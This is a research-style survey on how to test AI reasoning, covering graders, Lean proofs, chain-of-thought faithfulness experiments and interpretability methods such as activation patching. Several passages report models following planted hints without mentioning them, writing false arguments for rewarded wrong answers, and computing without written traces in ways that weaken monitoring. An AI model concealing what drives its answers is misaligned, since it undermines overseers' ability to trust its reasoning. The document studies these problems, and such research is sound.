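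A grader can reasonably doubt a solution that contradicts an answer known to be correct, but it should then report that the conclusion is wrong rather than fault a sound step. Reference answers are also less reliable than the prompt implied. Yeadon and colleagues closely examined 99 of the exam's physics questions and found that 16 had an incorrect or unphysical reference answer.

A test of a grader should therefore withhold the correct answer, at least at first. Showing the answer after the grader has given its verdict can still help it locate an error. Graders tested this way identified the first false step in 41.8% of flawed solutions, more than under any other condition.

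A test should report results for right-answer and wrong-answer solutions separately, because a combined score can hide the fact that a grader only compares answers. It should also score whether the grader identifies the right step, since a grader can correctly flag a solution as flawed while objecting to the wrong step. Accepting flags one step before or after the labeled step raised the graders' scores by 11 to 14 percentage points, but it would have raised the scores of randomly placed flags by 14 to 19, so it does not make the scoring much fairer.

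### Why the error rates differ

Other studies seem to find far more bad reasoning behind right answers than the physics study did. Pham and colleagues found that 49.5% of solutions with at least one unsupported step still reached the right answer. Wang and colleagues used a jury to check 1,920 solutions that the model Nemotron 3 Super wrote for problems from AIME 2026, a school maths competition. The jury found an average of 0.17 fatal defects per solution when the answer was right and 2.31 when it was wrong.

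These figures have different denominators. The GRACE figure is the share of flawed solutions that reach the correct answer, not the share of correct answers that come from flawed solutions. The published counts allow a fairer comparison.

| Study | Share of flawed solutions with a right answer | Share of right answers with a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Yeadon and colleagues | 24/107 = 22% | 24/154 = 16% |
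| Pham and colleagues | 49.5% | – |
| Wang and colleagues | 505/877 = 58% | 505/1,536 = 33% |
| Xia and colleagues | – | 17–41% |

The first column, the share of flawed solutions that reach the right answer, rises with a model's accuracy even if its reasoning stays the same. Suppose 15% of right-answer solutions and all wrong-answer solutions contain an error. Then 13% of the flawed solutions reach the right answer if the model is right half the time, and 57% do if it is right 90% of the time.

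The studies also count different things as errors. Yeadon and colleagues count false claims, while Pham and colleagues count any claim that the supplied text doesn't support, including true facts from elsewhere. Pham and colleagues call such steps "unfaithful", though not in the usual sense of the word. The jury in Wang's study grades defects from minor to fatal, and the 33% includes minor ones. Solutions with right answers had 0.17 fatal defects on average, so at most about 17% of them had any.

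Solution length also matters, because each extra step is another chance for an error. The GRACE solutions average about five steps, the flawed physics solutions typically have 10 to 13, and the competition solutions average 154, including false starts. The models also differ in strength. Most of the GRACE solutions came from small models, and Xia's models date from 2024 or earlier, while the physics solutions came from three of the strongest models available when the study began.

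Pham and colleagues chose their test solutions because model judges had disagreed about them, so the 49.5% does not describe ordinary output. Wang's figures rest on the jury's verdicts, which were not checked against human labels. The jurors did not see the reference answers, but they may have been able to solve many of the problems. If so, recognizing a wrong answer could have led them to find more fatal defects, as a conflicting reference did in the physics study.

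### Turning a solution into a graph

A list of steps doesn't show which step depends on which. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn solutions of logic puzzles into graphs. Each node is a claim, such as "row 3, column 4 is 9", and each arrow runs from a premise to a conclusion. A puzzle program then checks the claims. One measure, first-error depth, counts the arrows in the longest chain from a starting claim to the earliest false one.

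Another measure, efficiency, describes how focused the solution is. The calculation puts equal weight on all the claims that have no premises and passes it along the arrows, dividing it equally where they branch. The entropy H measures how widely the weight spreads over the claims. With |V| claims in total, and |C*| claims needed to state the answer,

η = (log|V| − H) / (log|V| − log|C*|)

If a solution has 100 claims, stating the answer takes 10 claims, and the weight is spread as widely as if it were divided evenly among 50 claims, then η = log 2 / log 10, or about 0.3. If the weight were concentrated on fewer claims, η would be closer to 1.

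Neither measure shows that the steps are valid. The puzzle program checks claims but not the inferences behind them, so it counts a lucky guess that a cell contains 9 as correct. Language models identify the inferences, and when the researchers checked 200 of these by hand, 75.5% were fully right.

*Can We Trust LLM's Logic?* (Revalor, Rehman and Pal, 2026) compares the graphs of 20 runs on the same question. Its coherence score is 1/(1 + d), where d is the average distance between pairs of graphs. If all 20 graphs are identical, the score is 1, even if the argument is bad.

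The same researchers also used the graphs to pick the most typical solution, and compared this choice with a majority vote on the answer. When the two methods disagreed and only one was right, the reasoning behind the correct answer was sound in 79.5% of cases on average for the graph method and 57.6% for the vote. The graph method had less effect on accuracy for stronger models.

### Machine-checked proof

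In mathematics, a proof checker can replace the grader's judgment. The best known is Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every inference follows from the axioms and from results already proved. Freer and Subramanian (2026) stress in *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes, that only the kernel needs to be trustworthy, so the proof itself can come from anywhere, including a language model. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), adds that people can export a proof and check it independently.

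Lean's kernel rejects a proof if a single step is false, so every proof it accepts has valid steps, and there is no equivalent of the 24 physics solutions. This works even for proofs that nobody can read. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, in about 17 million lines of Lean. A day after the announcement, the organization that develops Lean ran the checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

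The kernel can't check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. Lean will accept 12 − 6 + 2 = 8 because the arithmetic is correct, so it can expose the faulty pencil rule only if the statement specifies how the price depends on the number of pencils. Even then, the definitions matter. Lean's division of whole numbers rounds down, so 13 ÷ 3 × 2 = 8 is a theorem, although 13 pencils at that rate cost £8.67.

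The same difficulty arose on a larger scale in September 2026, when OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, as a paper with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the paper (*OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hindustan Times). Hansen thinks that the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI suggests that its models may have found two different proofs. Either way, the Lean check doesn't establish that the steps in the paper are valid.

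The second case is OpenAI's proof that Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists as a rigorous mathematical object. Five physicists checked that the Lean statement matched the problem and said they were satisfied, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. A hostile blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, objects that the proof establishes a weak kind of existence, which the official description of the problem rules out unless the proof also establishes further properties. Lean can't settle this dispute over what the problem asks, because it only checks whether the steps follow.

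## Testing whether written reasoning produces the answer

A solution can be valid even if the model didn't use it to reach the answer. Checking that every step is correct therefore can't show whether the model worked out the answer that way or remembered it. To find out, an evaluator has to change the written steps and see whether the answer changes too.

### Changing the trace but not the question

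The evaluator keeps the question q fixed, replaces the model's own trace r with another text r′, and lets the model finish. If a is the answer that the model gave with its own trace, its dependence on the trace is

D = P(a | q, r) − P(a | q, r′)

A value near 0 means that the model gives the same answer with either text. A value near 1 means that the model almost never gives that answer without the original trace.

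Suppose a model calculates the price of the 12 pencils by writing "12 ÷ 3 = 4, 4 × 2 = 8", and an evaluator runs the model 100 times with each of five versions of this trace. The counts are invented.

| Trace given to the model | £8 | £10 | Other | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98 | 0 | 2 | – |
| Reworded | 97 | 0 | 3 | 0.01 |
| Cut after "12 ÷ 3 = 4" | 95 | 0 | 5 | 0.03 |
| Replaced with dots | 62 | 3 | 35 | 0.36 |
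| Changed to "12 ÷ 3 = 5", then continued by the model | 40 | 56 | 4 | 0.58 |

The first two differences are small enough to be due to chance. With dots in place of the working, the model still often prices the pencils correctly, but less often than with the working. Inserting a mistake has the largest effect, and nearly all the answers it made wrong became £10, the cost of five groups of pencils.

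The size of an effect also depends on whether it is measured in probability or log probability. A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.90 and a fall from 0.10 to 0.01 both give a D of 0.09, but the natural logarithm falls by 0.1 in the first case and 2.3 in the second. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), which compares traces in different languages, reports effects on both scales. One of its estimates is slightly positive in probability but slightly negative in log probability.

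### Cuts, mistakes, rewording and dots

These four replacements come from Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 traces per question, averaging four sentences each.

"Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" reports a test that cut each trace after every sentence in turn and asked the model for an answer at each cut. The summary score, called the area over the curve, is roughly the share of cuts that changed the answer. It was 0.44 for algebra word problems and 0.02 for easy science questions, where the model had nearly always settled on its answer before writing anything. The science traces can still be correct, because someone who sees an answer at once can still explain correctly why it is right.

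The researchers had another model rewrite one sentence of the reasoning to include an error, and the original model continued from there. The scores ranged from 0.52 for algebra to 0.07 for easy science. They may be slightly too low, because the researchers judged only about 80% of the inserted mistakes, or somewhat more, to be plausible.

The researchers reworded written reasoning to test whether a model hides information in its choice of words. Accuracy stayed about the same on almost every task, which suggests that the model does not. They reworded only the beginning of each trace, because the last sentences usually state the answer and would have given it away.

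Replacing a model's written reasoning with dots tests whether it benefits just from having more text to process before it answers. In 2023 the dots didn't raise accuracy, but that result is now out of date. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had Claude Opus 4.5 answer competition maths problems without any working. Adding meaningless filler before the answer, such as a count from 1 upward, raised its accuracy from 45% to 51%. Some recent models can therefore do useful computation while processing text that contains no reasoning.

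Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight tasks, removing the trace changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than those of the largest model. They describe the larger models' reasoning as less faithful. But larger models can solve more of the questions without writing out their reasoning, so the comparison may show only that they need the trace less. The researchers acknowledge that they had no independent way to find out how the model reached its answers.

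### Planted hints

Another method adds a cue to the question and leaves the trace unedited. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues used worked examples that favored a particular answer. The models' answers followed this bias, but their traces gave other reasons without mentioning the bias.

The usual version gives the model each question with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is A. The score is

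mention rate = (hint-driven answers whose trace mentions the hint) / (all hint-driven answers)

In 2025 Anthropic tested two reasoning models, which are trained to write long traces before they answer. When they used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. For a group of hints that included answers obtained through unauthorized access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Traces that omitted the hint were longer on average, so the models weren't leaving it out to save space.

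Anthropic then trained Claude on hard maths and coding problems, expecting a model that relied more on its reasoning to report it more fully. The mention rate rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose these answers over 99% of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned doing so in under 2% of traces. They often wrote a false argument for the wrong answer instead.

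A mention rate also depends on the scoring method and on which text is scored. *Lie to Me* (2026) puts DeepSeek R1's rate at 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure, but it used different questions, hints and classifiers. A keyword search in the same study found acknowledgments of the hints in 95.5% of R1's thinking texts. For another model, GPT-OSS-120B, the search found them in 93.0% of thinking texts but in none of the answers shown to the user.

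*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that the thinking text and the visible answer differed over the hint in 55.4% of 10,506 cases across 12 open models. The rate ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. The study counts a case as influenced whenever the model chose the wrong option the hint suggested, so it probably includes some mistakes the model would have made without the hint.

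A reasoning trace can leave out a hint and still be faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the objection that a trace may be incomplete because the model had a limited budget for writing it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces each trace that failed the hint test with three dots. If the answer changes, the study counts the trace as faithful by that measure, because the model was using it.

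That is a fair correction to the claim that such traces do nothing. But a hint could lead a model to write a false argument for option C, which could then lead it to answer C. The trace would pass the test that replaces it with dots and still mislead readers, so that test and the hint test measure different things.

### Borrowing a trace from another question

Dots and inserted mistakes are unlike what a model would normally write. Causal mediation analysis avoids this problem by using a trace from a different version of the question. It measures how much of the question's effect on the answer passes through the trace and how much bypasses it. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Paul and colleagues that paired problems with traces written for altered versions of those problems.

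Let q be the question about 12 pencils, with trace r, and let q′ be the same question about 15 pencils, with trace r′. If a is now the answer £10, then

total effect = P(a | q′, r′) − P(a | q, r)

indirect effect = P(a | q, r′) − P(a | q, r)

direct effect = P(a | q′, r) − P(a | q, r)

Suppose the model never answers £10 when given the original question and its own trace. It answers £10 in 50% of runs when only the trace is swapped for the one about 15 pencils, in 25% when only the question is changed to 15 pencils, and in 97% when both are changed. The indirect effect is then 0.50, the direct effect is 0.25 and the total effect is 0.97. The direct and indirect effects don't add up to the total, because the remaining 0.22 appears only when the question and the trace both concern 15 pencils.

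Under the strictest definition of faithfulness, the direct effect should be zero. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) defines faithfulness this way for robots that write out their reasoning before they act. Each step must depend only on the one before it, so that the input affects the action only through the trace. A robot built this way could never check a doubtful step against what its camera shows. For a model that answers questions, some direct effect is desirable, since it would have to reread the question to notice that the trace is about the wrong number of pencils.

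### Inserting a flawed argument

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) tried to allow for models that notice a flaw. Their benchmark has 7,186 items in seven areas, including maths, code, law and paper review. For each item, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. They put this argument at the start of a model's thinking, as if the model had written it, let the model continue, and compared the result with an ordinary run.

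RFEval is based on the stance of each part of the output, meaning the answer that the part supports. A model's reasoning counts as faithful on an item only if it meets three conditions:

- In the ordinary run, the reasoning, any explanation and the final answer all take the same stance.
- The same is true after the insertion, counting the inserted argument as part of the reasoning. A change of stance is allowed if the model identifies the flaw that justifies it.
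- The insertion has an effect, so that either the new reasoning or the new answer takes a different stance from the ordinary run.

The researchers left out cases in which the flawed argument supported the model's existing position, because the third condition would mean little in those cases. They tested 12 open models and found that 49.7% of the remaining cases were unfaithful. The share of faithful cases ranged from 26% for Magistral-Small to 73% for Qwen3-32B, and averaged 24% on code, 28% on maths and 70% on legal questions.

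Most failures came from inconsistency after the insertion. Han and colleagues suggest that a model has to fix a mistake in code or maths before it can finish, so it often does so without comment, whereas a legal argument can develop in several ways.

In the pencil question, for example, the ordinary run produces £8. The inserted argument contains the error 12 ÷ 3 = 5, which leads to a price of £10.

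| What the model does next | Consistent? | Any effect? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees, and answers £10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reasons toward £10, then answers £8 without comment | No | Yes | No |
| Switches to £8 without comment, and answers £8 | No | No | No |
| Writes that 12 ÷ 3 is 4, not 5, and answers £8 | Yes | No | No |

The last row is a problem for the benchmark, which counts the case as unfaithful even though the model has done what a careful reasoner should do. Because the model returns to its original answer, the formula shows no effect. The benchmark's second condition allows for open correction, but its third penalizes it. Open corrections probably account for only a minority of the 49.7%, since a missing effect was a less common cause of failure than inconsistency.

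The same flaw complicates the study's findings about training. Supervised training, in which a model imitates worked solutions, left the scores about the same or somewhat lower. Adding reinforcement learning, which mainly rewards correct answers, then lowered them from 60% to 46% for MiMo-7B and from 61% to 51% for Olmo-3-7B. Han and colleagues point out that such rewards don't require the reasoning to match the answer. Reinforcement learning might also have made the models better at catching mistakes, which would lower their scores even when they corrected the mistakes openly.

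### When a good correction looks like unfaithfulness

*Fragile Thoughts* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) tested how robust 13 models are to corrupted reasoning steps. It gave the models the first few steps of solutions to GSM8K problems and asked them to finish. It corrupted the steps in five ways, using 100 problems for each, and compared the models' accuracy on the corrupted and clean versions.

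| Corruption | Average accuracy, clean | Average accuracy, corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic | 96.4% | 78.4% |
| Changed units | 94.8% | 86.2% |
| False equation credited to the problem's author | 96.4% | 93.5% |
| Missing steps | 95.2% | 93.0% |
| Irrelevant additions | 97.8% | 97.4% |

Some of the losses from changed units may not reflect real mistakes, since many questions don't specify the unit for the answer. The effect of wrong arithmetic is much clearer and varied greatly between models. Ministral 3B fell from 80% to 22%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 98% to 99%.

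The study treats a small drop as a good result. A dependence score calculated from the same runs would instead rank Ministral 3B as the most faithful of the 13 models and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least faithful. Neither interpretation explains why Claude's answers hardly changed.

In one solution, the inserted step wrongly gave 42 + 14 as 54, and GPT-4o mini halved the 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. In another, the inserted step gave 40 − 7 as 89. Gemini 3 Flash called this a typo, recalculated the result as 33 and got the right total. Mistral Large said it would correct any mistakes and also got the right total, but it never said which step was wrong.

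A changed answer is ambiguous too. In one problem, the inserted step was the false claim that the problem's author thinks 40 + 5 = 4. Ministral 8B reinterpreted the whole question and answered 60 instead of 45, without using the false sum. A simple dependence score would treat this change as evidence that the model follows its reasoning, although the inserted step doesn't imply the new answer.

### Telling repair from disregard

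The most direct check is to work out in advance which answer an edit should produce. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) changes one intermediate value in a task and uses a program to recompute everything that depends on it. The model passes if it gives the recomputed answer. A separate version makes an edit that shouldn't change the answer, which shows how often editing by itself disrupts the model. The study includes traces that led to wrong answers as well as right ones.

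The evaluator then has to read the runs in which the answer stayed the same. In the invented pencil example, 40 of 100 runs still reached £8 after the division was changed to 5. Suppose 31 of them include a note pointing out the error, six recalculate without mentioning it, and three continue with five groups but still end with £8. Only the last three contradict their written reasoning, so scoring all 40 as unfaithful would greatly overcount unfaithful runs. The six recalculations are harder to classify because the new working may well have produced the answer, even though the trace omits any mention of the correction.

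Evaluators can also test a model by removing its trace. If the model ignores the trace, neither removing nor corrupting it should have much effect. If the model uses the trace but also checks it, removal should lower accuracy, while an obvious mistake should do little harm. An evaluator needs both measurements because one doesn't predict the other. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* measured how much traces contributed to answers and how models responded when the same traces contradicted verified evidence. Across different ways of producing the answer, how much a trace contributed did not show how the model would respond to the contradiction.

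An evaluator can also edit the reasoning without introducing an error. Suppose a model has to choose a whole number, multiply it by 3 and add 4. It writes "I choose 12", and the evaluator changes this to "I choose 20". Because 20 is also a valid choice, even a careful model has no reason to reject it, and the answer should change from 40 to 64. If the model still answers 40, it was using a choice it had made outside the text.

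These distinctions matter more when developers use a dependence score in training. *Why2Speak* (2026) gives a model a reward of 1 for a correct decision, or 1.3 if the model would have decided differently after a shortened version of its reasoning. A model that is right from the start therefore receives less than one that starts with the wrong decision and corrects it. The bonus encourages the model to use its written reasoning, but it could also encourage the model to delay a decision it could have made at once.

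### Models that need less written reasoning

The newest models make this harder because they can solve difficult problems without writing anything down. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on these tests, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

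Researchers measure how well a model can solve problems without written reasoning by making it answer immediately and comparing its results with the time people need. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks, using prompts and output restrictions to enforce immediate answers. The human times can be rough; in Redwood Research's earlier study of maths problems, Claude Opus 4.5 estimated them. Errors in those estimates would change the results, but an increase from six minutes to 40 is too large to dismiss easily.

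OpenAI found a similar trend between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that OpenAI attributed it partly to greater ability and partly to model design, training methods and efforts to save computing costs.

A model that can solve a problem without a written trace may still use the trace when it writes one, but such easy problems are a poor test. If a model can do school maths in one step, corrupting its written steps on GSM8K will reveal little about how it reasons on problems it can't solve that way. The evaluator should first measure accuracy without a trace and then choose problems where that accuracy is low. Anthropic made a similar point about its own hint study, whose questions were not hard enough to require written reasoning.

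*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning traces tend to be faithful when the model needs them to reach the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) describes exceptions.

Outside researchers also have trouble running these tests on the strongest models. Han and colleagues found that companies often protect a model's thinking text against editing. When they put the flawed argument into the conversation instead, the models tended to treat it as the user's. Correcting a user's mistake differs from correcting one's own, so most evidence from edited traces still concerns open models.

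### Evidence without a full explanation

Barez and colleagues argued in 2025 that a chain of thought is not an explanation. *Position* (2026) cites them for the objection that traces are imprecise, fragile and misleading because they are not guaranteed to match how the model decides. The hint studies support this objection, since a reader of those traces would usually have been wrong about why the model gave its answer.

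One reply is that the objection expects too much of a trace. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* describes a proposal to treat the trace as an "externalized computational state", more like notes on scrap paper than a message to a reader. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) similarly describes it as something a model learns to produce because it helps with the output. Notes can be essential to a calculation and still leave out much of it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, accept that reading traces will miss some misbehavior but recommend it alongside other safety methods.

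A trace can become less useful for explaining a model's answers while remaining useful for detecting problems. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tested models that developers had trained to write shorter traces. The shorter traces were mostly less useful for predicting the models' answers to related questions, but they revealed outside influences about as often as before.

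A useful test is to predict the model's answer to a similar question from its written trace, because this doesn't require editing the trace. If a model writes "12 − 6 + 2 = 8" to find the price of 12 pencils, and that calculation produced its answer, it should answer £11 for 15 pencils. If it answers £10, it probably used some other method, and the trace is a poor explanation even though £8 and £10 are the correct prices.

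For most purposes the defenders of reasoning traces have the better argument, as long as nobody treats an omission as proof that something had no influence. If a model writes "the note says A, so I'll pick A", that is strong evidence that the note influenced its answer. But R1 left out 61% of the hints it used in Anthropic's test, so the lack of any mention is very weak evidence that a model ignored the note. Someone monitoring thousands of runs could still catch many problems by reading traces, but for any single answer, a trace that shows no problem wouldn't rule one out.

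Editing the written reasoning also can't test computation that never appears in it. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) lists several methods that do more than edit text, including one that removes the knowledge behind a written step from the network's parameters and checks whether the answer changes.

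## Testing whether the internal computation follows the claimed procedure

Accuracy can't show which procedure a network follows, even if the test covers every possible input. Three networks that add the digits a, b and c could all score 100% on the 1,000 possible inputs while one computes (a + b) + c, another computes a + (b + c), and the third has memorized every answer. They differ only in their intermediate values, so an evaluator has to find those values inside the network, change them, and see how the answer changes. This test doesn't establish whether the procedure is a good one.

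### What a probe can show

Evaluators often start with a probe, as the orbit studies did when they looked for force in a network's activations (the values of its neurons on a given input). A successful probe shows that the activations contain enough information to work out the quantity, but the probe may do part of the calculation. For example, if a network stores a and b in separate neurons and never adds them, a linear probe that gives both neurons a weight of 1 will still output a + b, with an R² of 1.

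In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger, Lu and colleagues trained BERT, an early transformer, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then compared probes with interventions on it. Probes could recover the logical relation between the sentences' object phrases at nearly every location the researchers tried, but interventions showed that BERT used this information at only a few of them. The overall pattern stayed the same when the researchers subtracted each probe's accuracy on a control task with random labels, a standard correction for probes that learn the task themselves.

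### Activation patching

To find out whether a network uses a value, the evaluator copies it from one run into another:

1. Run the network on one input, called the source, and save the activations at a chosen location.
2. Run it on another input, the base, and replace the activations at that location with the saved ones.
3. Let the network finish, and record its output.

Activation patching replaces some of a network's activations with values copied from another run. Some versions set the activations to zero or add noise instead, but copied values have the advantage that the network produces them itself. Patching with values from another input is also called an interchange intervention.

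The result of an intervention is stronger evidence when the evaluator predicts the exact output and not just that it will change. Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, altered 20 neurons at a time in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. Pushing the network away from the right digit worked every time for nine of the ten digits. Pushing it toward one particular wrong digit worked only about 60% of the time for seven of the ten, and less often for the other three.

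### Adding three numbers

Geiger and colleagues explain the method with a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. The hypothesis is that the network first computes S = a + b at some location L and then adds c. On the base input (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. On the source input (4, 5, 6), S should be 9. If the evaluator copies the activations at L from the source run into the base run, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12.

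An output of 12 rules out only some alternatives. Each number in this source is 3 higher than the corresponding number in the base, so replacing any two raises the total by 6. A different source, such as (7, 0, 2), would distinguish the remaining alternatives.

| What location L holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (7, 0, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 10 |
| b + c | 12 | 3 |
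| a + c | 12 | 11 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 9 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

The evaluator therefore needs many pairs. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of pairs for which the patched network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. For a set D of base inputs x and source inputs x′,

IIA = (1/|D|) Σ 1[ N(x; L ← x′) = A(x; S ← x′) ]

Let N(x; L ← x′) be the network's output on x when the activations at location L are replaced with those from x′, and let A(x; S ← x′) be the algorithm's output on x when S is set to its value from x′. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the fraction of ordered pairs (x, x′) for which the two outputs match. With three digits per input, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs. If the outputs match for 920,000 of those pairs, IIA is 92%.

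Even an intervention at a useless location matches the algorithm's prediction for some pairs of inputs, because the algorithm sometimes predicts no change. Two random pairs of digits, for example, have the same sum 6.7% of the time. Such matches are much more common when a task has only two possible answers, so Geiger and colleagues concentrated on pairs of inputs for which the predicted output changes.

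If the match holds for every possible intervention, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, a simpler description that responds to interventions in the same way. Real networks rarely match perfectly. Geiger and colleagues took 1,000 examples that BERT had answered correctly and searched for the largest group in which every pair behaved as predicted. They found sizeable groups for almost every intermediate step of the logical procedure. The groups were much smaller for an older kind of network, which got only 46% of the sentence problems right, compared with 88.5% for BERT.

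### When no single neuron holds the value

A network can spread S over several neurons. Suppose two neurons mix it with c,

h₁ = 0.6S + 0.8c and h₂ = 0.8S − 0.6c

and later layers compute the total as 1.4h₁ + 0.2h₂. Copying only h₁ from the source (4, 5, 6) into the base (1, 2, 3) gives 14.4, and copying only h₂ gives 6.6. But the combination 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ equals S. If the evaluator sets that combination to 9 and keeps c at 3, the neurons become 7.8 and 5.4 and the output is 12.

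*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), the standard method for finding such combinations. DAS learns a rotation of the activations that makes patched outputs match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. In the original version, the evaluator had to search by hand for the number of dimensions the variable occupies. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that learns this number during training and applied it to the language model Alpaca.

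A perfect IIA still doesn't prove that the network has computed S by the time it reaches L. If L holds a and b separately and the network adds them later, copying both digits has the same effect as copying their sum. This happened in the original DAS experiments, which found perfect matches for two variables, one recording whether two inputs were equal and the other whether one word entailed another. The entailment variable could be broken down into parts that only identified the words, but the equality variable could not.

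### How Claude adds two numbers

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) uses a related method to study addition in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers replaced parts of the network with components that were easier to interpret, traced how these influenced one another, and tested the connections with interventions.

To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths at once. One estimated the total, and the other computed the last digit from the 6 and the 9. If the estimate puts the total between 88 and 97 and the last digit is 5, the total must be 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens.

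Every step of that description is valid and the answer is right, so checking the answer and the steps would not have revealed the mismatch. The model presumably learned to describe addition from people's explanations, and developed its own method separately during training. However, it gave this description after it had answered. If it had written out the carrying first, it might have used what it wrote, so the result doesn't show that its reasoning traces are unfaithful in general.

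### Benchmark results

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares several methods for finding variables like S in language models with up to 8 billion parameters. One of the variables is the carried 1 in addition. The model should answer 42 for 17 + 25, but patching in the carry value from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, should change the answer to 32.

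The table gives IIA in percent for the largest model, Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over its layers, with the best layer's score in parentheses. The last two rows come from a competition based on the benchmark, which Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*.

| Method | Position of the right option | Continent of a city | Carried 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
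| Copying all activations at the location | 46 (68) | 53 (62) | 35 (45) |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 58 (65) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) |
| Selected neurons | 66 (73) | 68 (80) | 47 (58) |
| DAS | 77 (91) | 75 (83) | 54 (65) |
| DAS with a simple non-linear step | – | 84 (89) | 53 (65) |
| DAS with a small non-linear network | 81 (94) | 83 (89) | – |

Sparse autoencoders are networks that re-express activations as many features, few of which are active at once. Researchers have used them widely to look for concepts inside language models, but here they did no better than choosing among the original neurons.

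Llama-3.1 8B gets 96% of the additions right, but the evidence that it uses a variable for the carried 1 is weak. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the model may not use such a variable, or may store it in a form that a rotation can't isolate. Anthropic's result makes the first explanation plausible, but it concerns a different model. The benchmark also excludes every example in which the model gets the base or source question wrong, so its scores don't show how these models make errors.

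A separate part of the benchmark tests methods for finding circuits, the sets of components and connections that a network needs for a task. It compares the circuit's preference for the right answer with the full network's, using

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m measures that preference for the circuit C, the full network N, and the network with every component disabled (∅). The score is the average distance of f from 1 over circuits of different sizes, so 0 is best. On Llama-3.1 8B, the best method scored 0.01 at working out who receives a gift in a sentence and 0.18 on hard school science questions, while random circuits scored 0.74 on both. A circuit shows which parts of the network matter, but the evaluator still has to work out what they compute.

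### A flexible enough map can match almost anything

DAS allows only rotations, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map between algorithm and network can be arbitrarily complex, then any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it, given a few assumptions:

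- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to line up with the algorithm's steps.

IIA can be 100% for the network that memorized all 1,000 sums, even though the network never adds anything, because a complex map can do the addition. The network's activations identify the input, so the map can convert the activations for (1, 2, 3) into "S = 3, c = 3". When the evaluator changes S to 9, the map converts "S = 9, c = 3" into the activations for an input such as (4, 5, 3). The network then outputs its memorized answer for that input, 12, which equals 9 + 3.

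Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models on the task of working out who receives a gift. With a non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) reached 100% on untrained models with random weights. The map also worked, though less well, on fully trained models that were too small to learn the task. For a model with 410 million parameters, the most complex map gave near-perfect scores throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps.

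A similar dispute about probes ended without an agreed answer. A complex probe can learn the task itself, while a simple one can miss information that the network stores in a complicated form.

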